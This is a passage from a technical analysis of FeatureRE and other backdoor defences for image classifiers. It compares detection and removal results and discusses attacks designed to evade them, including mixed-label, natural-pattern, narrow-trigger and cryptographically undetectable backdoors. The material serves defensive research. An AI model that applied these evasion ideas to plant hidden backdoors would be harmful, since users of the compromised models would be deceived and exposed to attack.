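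Other attacks were also harder to remove on those datasets. BadNets and Blend still succeeded 100% of the time on the traffic signs, and IAD kept an ASR of 27% on ImageNet. FeatureRE's near-perfect results on CIFAR-10 therefore don't fully extend to these datasets, even for the attacks it handles best.

#### What success on WaNet and IAD means

WaNet and IAD account for four of the five tests behind the original figure of 0.26%. In the BAN tests, plain fine-tuning reduced the ASR of both attacks to about 1% or less. Since a defence that ignores the subspace can do nearly as well, a low ASR on these attacks is weak evidence that FeatureRE has found the units responsible.

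Fine-tuning had the same effect on larger datasets. On the 200-class ImageNet subset, it cut WaNet's ASR from 99.74% to 0.78%, but BA also fell from 77% to 67%. Fine-tuning was less effective on a Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer, where IAD still had an ASR of 55% afterward.

FeatureRE has a practical advantage when clean data is scarce, because it removes backdoors without retraining the network. Retraining is much less reliable with only 100 clean images than with the 2,500 CIFAR-10 images (5% of the training set) that the BAN group used for fine-tuning. In the original tests, Neural Attention Distillation left the attack success rate at 28% for WaNet and 34% for IAD, while FeatureRE brought both below 0.4%.

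For WaNet, the ASR after flipping depended on the size of the mask. When Wang and colleagues limited the mask to 1% of the features, or about 82 units, the ASR was still 57.75%. At the default of 5%, or about 410 units, it was 0.04%. This suggests that the backdoor depended on more than 82 units, although a better search might have found a more effective set of 82.

In the BTI-DBF results, FeatureRE rarely identified the right target for WaNet or IAD, yet flipping its masked units removed both backdoors almost completely. Its masks may have been right even though its generated images were wrong. Or these backdoors may be so fragile that flipping almost any few hundred units would break them, as a little retraining does.

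To help decide between these explanations, one could flip the same number of randomly chosen units, or the units that FeatureRE marks for a non-target label, and compare the ASR. None of the three sets of removal results includes this control. If the backdoor survived random flips but not FeatureRE's, that would be much stronger evidence for its subspace than a near-zero ASR alone.

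## Which triggers violate the geometric assumptions?

FeatureRE can miss a backdoor either because the backdoor lacks the geometry the method assumes or because the search fails to find that geometry. The detection rate alone doesn't show which failure occurred. Attacks that break a particular assumption help distinguish the two failures, although some triggers that seem certain to break an assumption do not.

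### A different target for each class

All-to-all attacks violate the assumption that a backdoor has a single target class. Wang and colleagues tested one in which a corner patch sends each class to the next one in the list. FeatureRE correctly flagged 9 of 10 backdoored ResNet-18 models and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 clean ones, an accuracy of 90%. Its accuracy on four other architectures was 80–85%. On full-size photographs, it detected 3 of 5 backdoored models, compared with 18 of 20 for the four main attacks.

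Flipping the masked units also worked, cutting the attack success rate from 92.02% to 1.15%. Benign accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points, the largest drop in the main removal tests. If each of the ten source-target pairs had needed a separate mask covering 5% of the units, a full repair could have flipped up to half the layer, which would probably have reduced accuracy much more. It may therefore be that the pairs share most of their trigger units and the picture's content determines the output label.

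In the BAN tests, Xu and colleagues got the opposite result on all-to-all versions of WaNet, IAD and BppAttack. The average ASR was 89.05% before FeatureRE's repair and 89.01% after it, while plain fine-tuning reduced it to 7.78%. But they ran FeatureRE only for target label 0, reasoning that its designers had built it for all-to-one attacks. Only one class in ten has label 0 as its target in these attacks, so even a perfect repair for that label would have left an ASR of about 80%. FeatureRE didn't achieve even that drop, but the test can't show what its search over pairs would have done.

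### Triggers that work on only one class

A source-specific backdoor has one target label but responds to the trigger only in pictures from chosen classes. SSDT, an attack that Xu and colleagues used to test BAN, combines this with a trigger that varies from picture to picture. In their version, the trigger made the network classify cars as aeroplanes and was meant to have no effect on other classes. Neural Cleanse detected none of the SSDT models. Xu and colleagues report that BAN resisted the attack while the other methods, including FeatureRE, failed. They attribute these failures to SSDT's backdoor features being close to benign ones.

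FeatureRE may have missed the trigger for a simpler reason. The test apparently used one search per target label, with pictures from all the classes together. If the trigger works only on cars, it affects one of the nine non-aeroplane classes, or about 11% of the pictures, but FeatureRE needs 80% to flag a label. Searching only the pair "car" and "aeroplane" would remove this obstacle, though the search would still have to handle a trigger that keeps changing.

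In practice, source-specific backdoors often send triggered pictures from other classes to the target class too. The attacker doesn't want this, but it helps a defender who searches over all classes. Yang and colleagues designed a "mixed-label" attack that reduces the effect by adding triggered pictures from the other classes to the training data with their true labels. The network's output then has to depend on the picture's content as well as the trigger, which violates the assumption that the trigger works independently of content.

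The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 trials in which each method found the right target, first for the ordinary source-specific attack and then for the mixed-label one.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | MMBD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 94%; 48% | 80%; 56% | 84%; 60% | 96%; 70% |
| Chessboard pattern | 70%; 42% | 28%; 22% | 86%; 52% | 78%; 66% |
| Single pixel | 78%; 10% | 80%; 42% | 100%; 84% | 100%; 94% |
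| Blend | 60%; 48% | 28%; 22% | 74%; 74% | 84%; 78% |

Detection fell in every case except BTI-DBF on Blend. Yang and colleagues did not test FeatureRE, but UNICORN similarly combines the trigger's features with the content of another picture. If the backdoor also depends on source-class features, that combination should fail whenever the second picture comes from a different class. FeatureRE might avoid this problem because its search over pairs takes all its pictures from one source class, but a version that pools the classes to save time would still have it.

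### Image changes above the limit

DFST, a 2021 attack, uses a generative network to change the whole style of a picture, for instance by giving it the colours of a sunset. Wang and colleagues cite it as an attack that defeats searches for small patches. They didn't test FeatureRE on DFST, although one of them, Shiqing Ma, had helped to design it.

FeatureRE can detect triggers that alter every pixel, as it did for most of the models with the filter attack. The strength of the change matters more. On CIFAR-10, a uniform shift of 40 of the 256 brightness levels is about twice what FeatureRE's default limit allows. Even the loosest limit that Wang and colleagues tried, which already caused more false alarms, would allow only about 30 levels.

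Such a trigger could have exactly the hidden geometry that FeatureRE relies on and still be outside the set of triggers it searches. It could also be easier to find than one would expect from these numbers, because the generator doesn't need to reproduce the attacker's picture. If a pale version of the sunset also activates the backdoor, FeatureRE can find that instead.

### Triggers that change from picture to picture

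FeatureRE detected most of the models backdoored with IAD or ISSBA, even though these attacks give each picture a different pattern, which seems incompatible with a few near-constant features. It also flagged all ten models with SIG, whose ripple covers the whole picture. In the vision transformer experiments, image-dependent triggers produced a common response in the later layers, where FeatureRE is applied, which may explain the IAD and ISSBA results.

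A trigger spread over the whole picture can also depend on a small part of the layer. For WaNet, flipping 1% of the features left the backdoor working on most pictures, but flipping 2%, about 164 units, reduced the ASR to 0.50%. Larger masks brought little further benefit. BA fell from 91.65% with a 6% mask to 90.08% with a 7% mask, presumably because the mask had begun to include units the network needs for clean pictures. WaNet is a fragile backdoor that fine-tuning also removes, so the exact percentage may not carry over to other attacks.

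Among the image-dependent triggers, FeatureRE failed most clearly on BppAttack, which it often missed and couldn't remove. (FeatureRE's original tests did not include BppAttack.) Yet BppAttack seems to have a compact set of backdoor features, because other methods that rely on one worked against it. BTI-DBF flagged every BppAttack model in the BAN tests, and deleting one direction from vision transformers blocked the attack almost completely.

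This makes FeatureRE's search a more likely cause of the failures than the geometry. BppAttack moves pictures towards the target class in feature space, and the published FeatureRE code steers away from that class, which might explain some of the failures. It can't explain all of them, because IAD moves pictures towards the target class in much the same way and FeatureRE detects IAD more often.

### Triggers that share features with clean pictures

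In a clean-label attack, the trigger appears in the training data only alongside ordinary features of the target class, so the network could learn to rely on the combination. FeatureRE detected 8 of 10 models backdoored with Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 clean models, an accuracy of 85%. Across five architectures, its accuracy averaged 84% for this attack and 97% for BadNets. Wang and colleagues suspect that the attack mixes benign and backdoor features, which they think also explains its lower attack success rate of 86.94%.

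That explanation fits poorly with some other results. SIG is also a clean-label attack, and FeatureRE detected every SIG model, with an ASR of 99.09%. In the CSO experiments, Turner and colleagues' trigger made pictures of other classes look slightly less like the target class to the network, while IAD made them look much more like it. In the BTI-DBF experiments, FeatureRE identified the right target more often for the clean-label attack than for BadNets.

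A weak backdoor may be enough to explain the misses. The attacker's own trigger worked on only 87% of pictures, not far above FeatureRE's 80% threshold. A slightly imperfect reconstruction could fall below the threshold even if the trigger's features were completely separate from the benign ones.

#### Attacks designed to blend in

Adap-Blend is designed more directly to reduce the separation between features. The attacker trains the network on pictures with incomplete versions of the trigger, so that triggered pictures are less likely to form their own group. Xu and colleagues again report that the existing methods failed, but in their results Neural Cleanse detected 18 of 20 models. They label those results "Adap-Patch", which is a related attack, so it is unclear which of the two they tested. In other experiments, described below, Neural Cleanse did noticeably worse on Adap-Blend than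 on BadNets.

An attacker can use a pattern that clean pictures already contain instead of disguising an artificial trigger. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, studied backdoors based on common corner patches or on the broad distribution of light and dark. The attack relabels training pictures in which the pattern occurs naturally, without altering the pictures.

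The backdoor was meant to survive distillation, in which a new "student" network learns to imitate the backdoored one using clean pictures. After distillation on ImageNet, BadNets, Blend, WaNet and an attack based on reflections all had an ASR below 1%. The natural patterns kept an ASR of 95–99% because they appeared repeatedly in the clean pictures.

Lee and colleagues also took the channels that contributed most to the target label on triggered pictures and ranked their activity on 20,000 clean pictures against that of ordinary channels. The top eight channels ranked, on average, at the 16th percentile for BadNets, the 22nd for Blend and the 1st for WaNet, but at the 52nd and 56th for the natural patterns. The backdoors with natural patterns therefore used channels that were about as active on clean pictures as ordinary ones.

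This directly challenges BTI-DBF, which looks for the backdoor among features that aren't needed to classify clean pictures. It is less clear that FeatureRE would fail. Its search requires a few units to take nearly fixed values and control the label, and a corner patch could still make them do this even if those units are also active on clean pictures. FeatureRE's repair would be more vulnerable than its search, since flipping useful units would reduce benign accuracy.

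Lee and colleagues didn't test these possibilities. The defences they tried included fine-tuning, pruning and filters for suspicious inputs, but no trigger-inversion method. One pruning method, which removes unusually sensitive channels, cut the ASR of the corner-patch version to zero in two networks. In those networks, the backdoor therefore still depended on channels the defender could identify and remove. The same method left the light-and-dark version with an ASR of at least 97%.

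### Does blending in cost the attacker accuracy?

Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker can't evade FeatureRE without lowering BA or ASR, because mixing trigger and content reduces one or the other. They trained networks with an extra penalty meant to make the trigger's effect depend on content. On these networks, FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, but BA was also lower than for an ordinary BadNets network (87.36% versus 94.34%), as was ASR (93.67% versus 99.98%).

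The fall in detection accuracy is worse than it looks, because clean models normally make up half the test, so random guessing would score 50%. If this test used the usual 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks, with one false alarm, 65% accuracy means FeatureRE found only 7 of the 20 backdoors. But the attack also more than doubled the error rate on clean pictures, from 5.7% to 12.6%, and a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect from a ResNet-18 might well become suspicious.

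Other ways of mixing the features need not reduce accuracy as much, as the rotated toy network showed. A penalty that conflicts with the main training objective usually reduces accuracy if its weight is too high, and Wang and colleagues report only one version.

Later attacks suggest that the price can be much lower:

- In Yang and colleagues' attack on CSO, which used part of a dog's face as the trigger for "dog", making the face more visible brought the trigger's features closer to the target class's own. BA stayed between 91.2% and 91.5%, and ASR rose from 88% to 100%.
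- After BAN's repair, which normally lowers accuracy a little, the SSDT network still had a BA of 93.29%. The backdoored network had probably been at least as accurate as that.
- With 1% of the ImageNet labels poisoned, the light-and-dark pattern of Lee and colleagues reached an ASR of 99.68% with a BA of 69.77%, compared with 69.76% for a clean network. At 3%, BA fell to 68.17%.

None of these is a perfect counterexample. The dog's face preserved accuracy but made the trigger more visible, and it still didn't evade CSO. Nobody measured whether the masked units in these networks were constant or independent of content, and overlap with a class's features is a different property from either. The results still refute the broader idea that a backdoor must lose accuracy if it shares features with clean pictures.

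*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), by four of the five researchers behind BAN, examined 12 attacks and 17 defences. Attacks designed to look inconspicuous in pixels or features still left prominent backdoor neurons, which defences could find by inspecting the network's parameters. This supports the few-units assumption for those attacks. The paper also introduces Grond, an attack that limits such traces during training while keeping accuracy high. Grond withstood the defences better than the other 12 attacks. It therefore seems that ordinary training concentrates backdoors in a few conspicuous neurons, but that backdoors can work without this concentration.

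The argument that attackers must trade accuracy for evasion is most persuasive when the attacker can only poison data and doesn't control training. FeatureRE's threat model also includes attackers who supply the finished network. They can try many training methods and release only a network that is accurate and whose backdoor is hard to detect.

### When the subspace exists but the search misses it

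The gradients that guide trigger inversion are useful when a rough approximation of the trigger has some effect. If only a nearly exact copy works, the search gets no signal until it is very close to the trigger, and a large step can overshoot it.

*Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang et al., 2024) measures how exact a trigger has to be by its "effective radius", the smallest change to the triggered part of an image that stops the backdoor from working, averaged over images. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse did better on triggers with a larger radius, and differences in radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in its performance.

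They explain this with a simplified search along a line, where the trigger lies in a valley of the loss function. Suppose a share q of the possible starting points lies outside the valley, and a search outside it has a probability p of jumping in at each step. If the steps inside are too small to jump out again, the chance of having found the valley after n steps is

1 − q(1 − p)ⁿ.

The theorem's printed formula can produce negative probabilities, but this one follows from the same model. With invented values of q = 0.8 and p = 0.01, the search succeeds within 400 steps 99% of the time. With q = 0.99 and p = 0.001, also invented, the valley is much narrower and the search succeeds only 34% of the time, although the trigger works equally well in both cases once someone has it.

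To test the idea on real networks, Zhu and colleagues poisoned the training data so that the backdoor responded only to close copies of the trigger. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is chance. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16 network, the change reduced Neural Cleanse's AUC on BadNets from 79.9% to 54.7% and K-Arm's from 85.3% to 60.1%. On Adap-Blend, Neural Cleanse's AUC fell from 67.1% to 54.2%.

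Pixel, an inversion method with a different optimisation procedure, fell only from 91.8% to 80.2% on BadNets. How well a narrow trigger evades inversion therefore depends on the optimisation procedure. The exact figures deserve some caution because the paper describes only two backdoored models for each combination of attack, dataset and architecture.

Before the change, the trigger that Neural Cleanse recovered from BadNets models on CIFAR-10 had an ASR of only 0.05% on a clean network. Afterwards, the recovered trigger had an ASR of 88.8% on a clean network and did not overlap with the attacker's patch, so the search had found a natural weakness instead of the planted backdoor. Training the network to ignore the recovered trigger lowered the real trigger's ASR by 80 percentage points before the change, but by only two after it.

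Zhu and colleagues tested only methods that search among pixels, so FeatureRE's performance on these networks is unknown. Moving the mask to the hidden features might not help, because FeatureRE takes its pattern from images that the generator produces. If only a very precise patch creates the right features, the generator still has to find that patch. BAN might be less affected, since it perturbs the network's weights and doesn't need to reconstruct a trigger.

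A researcher who knows the real trigger could distinguish the two kinds of failure by training the generator to reproduce it and starting FeatureRE's search from there. If the search then finds a small mask that works, the subspace exists and the ordinary search failed to find it. If it finds no such mask, the backdoor probably lacks the assumed geometry, provided the trigger is within the limit on image change. This test would be especially useful for BppAttack and for the BadNets models that FeatureRE missed.

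### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Cryptographic backdoors are the extreme case of a narrow trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient detector, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. They gave two main constructions, which hide the backdoor from defenders with different levels of access.

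An attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier using a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The network behaves normally unless slight changes to the input encode a valid signature. A defender who can only submit inputs and observe the outputs has no practical way to find an input on which the backdoored network differs from the original.

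FeatureRE's defender can read the weights, and so might notice the part of the network that checks signatures. But finding a working trigger would still require forging a signature, so the defender could recognise the backdoor and still be unable to reconstruct its trigger.

Such a network could even have the geometry that FeatureRE assumes. Suppose that one hidden unit equals 1 when the signature is valid and 0 otherwise, and that the head outputs the target label whenever the unit is 1. The backdoor would then occupy a single unit and have the same value there whatever the picture shows. Setting that unit to 1 would activate the backdoor on any clean picture. But to rule out meaningless feature values, FeatureRE accepts only those that its generator can produce from a picture. The generator can't forge signatures, so FeatureRE wouldn't find this backdoor.

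The other construction hides the backdoor even from a defender who can see all the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple models where training adjusts only the final layer, on top of randomly chosen features. The attacker draws those features from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret structure. Telling it apart from the usual distribution would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

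These proofs show that if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient method can rule out backdoors in every possible network, whether it searches pixels, features or weights. So if a supplier has the skill and motive to use such a construction, a clean result from FeatureRE doesn't prove that the supplier's network has no backdoor.

These results have little bearing on a ResNet-18 trained on pictures with a yellow square in the corner. Ordinary poisoning uses no secret key, and training doesn't optimize for hiding what the network learns. The proof for defenders who can see the weights also doesn't cover deep networks trained in the usual way. Detection rates for ordinary attacks have to be measured by experiment, and many of those backdoors are easy to find.

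However, the gap between theory and practice may be narrowing, since the backdoors that Choudhary and colleagues planted directly in network weights largely defeated trigger inversion.
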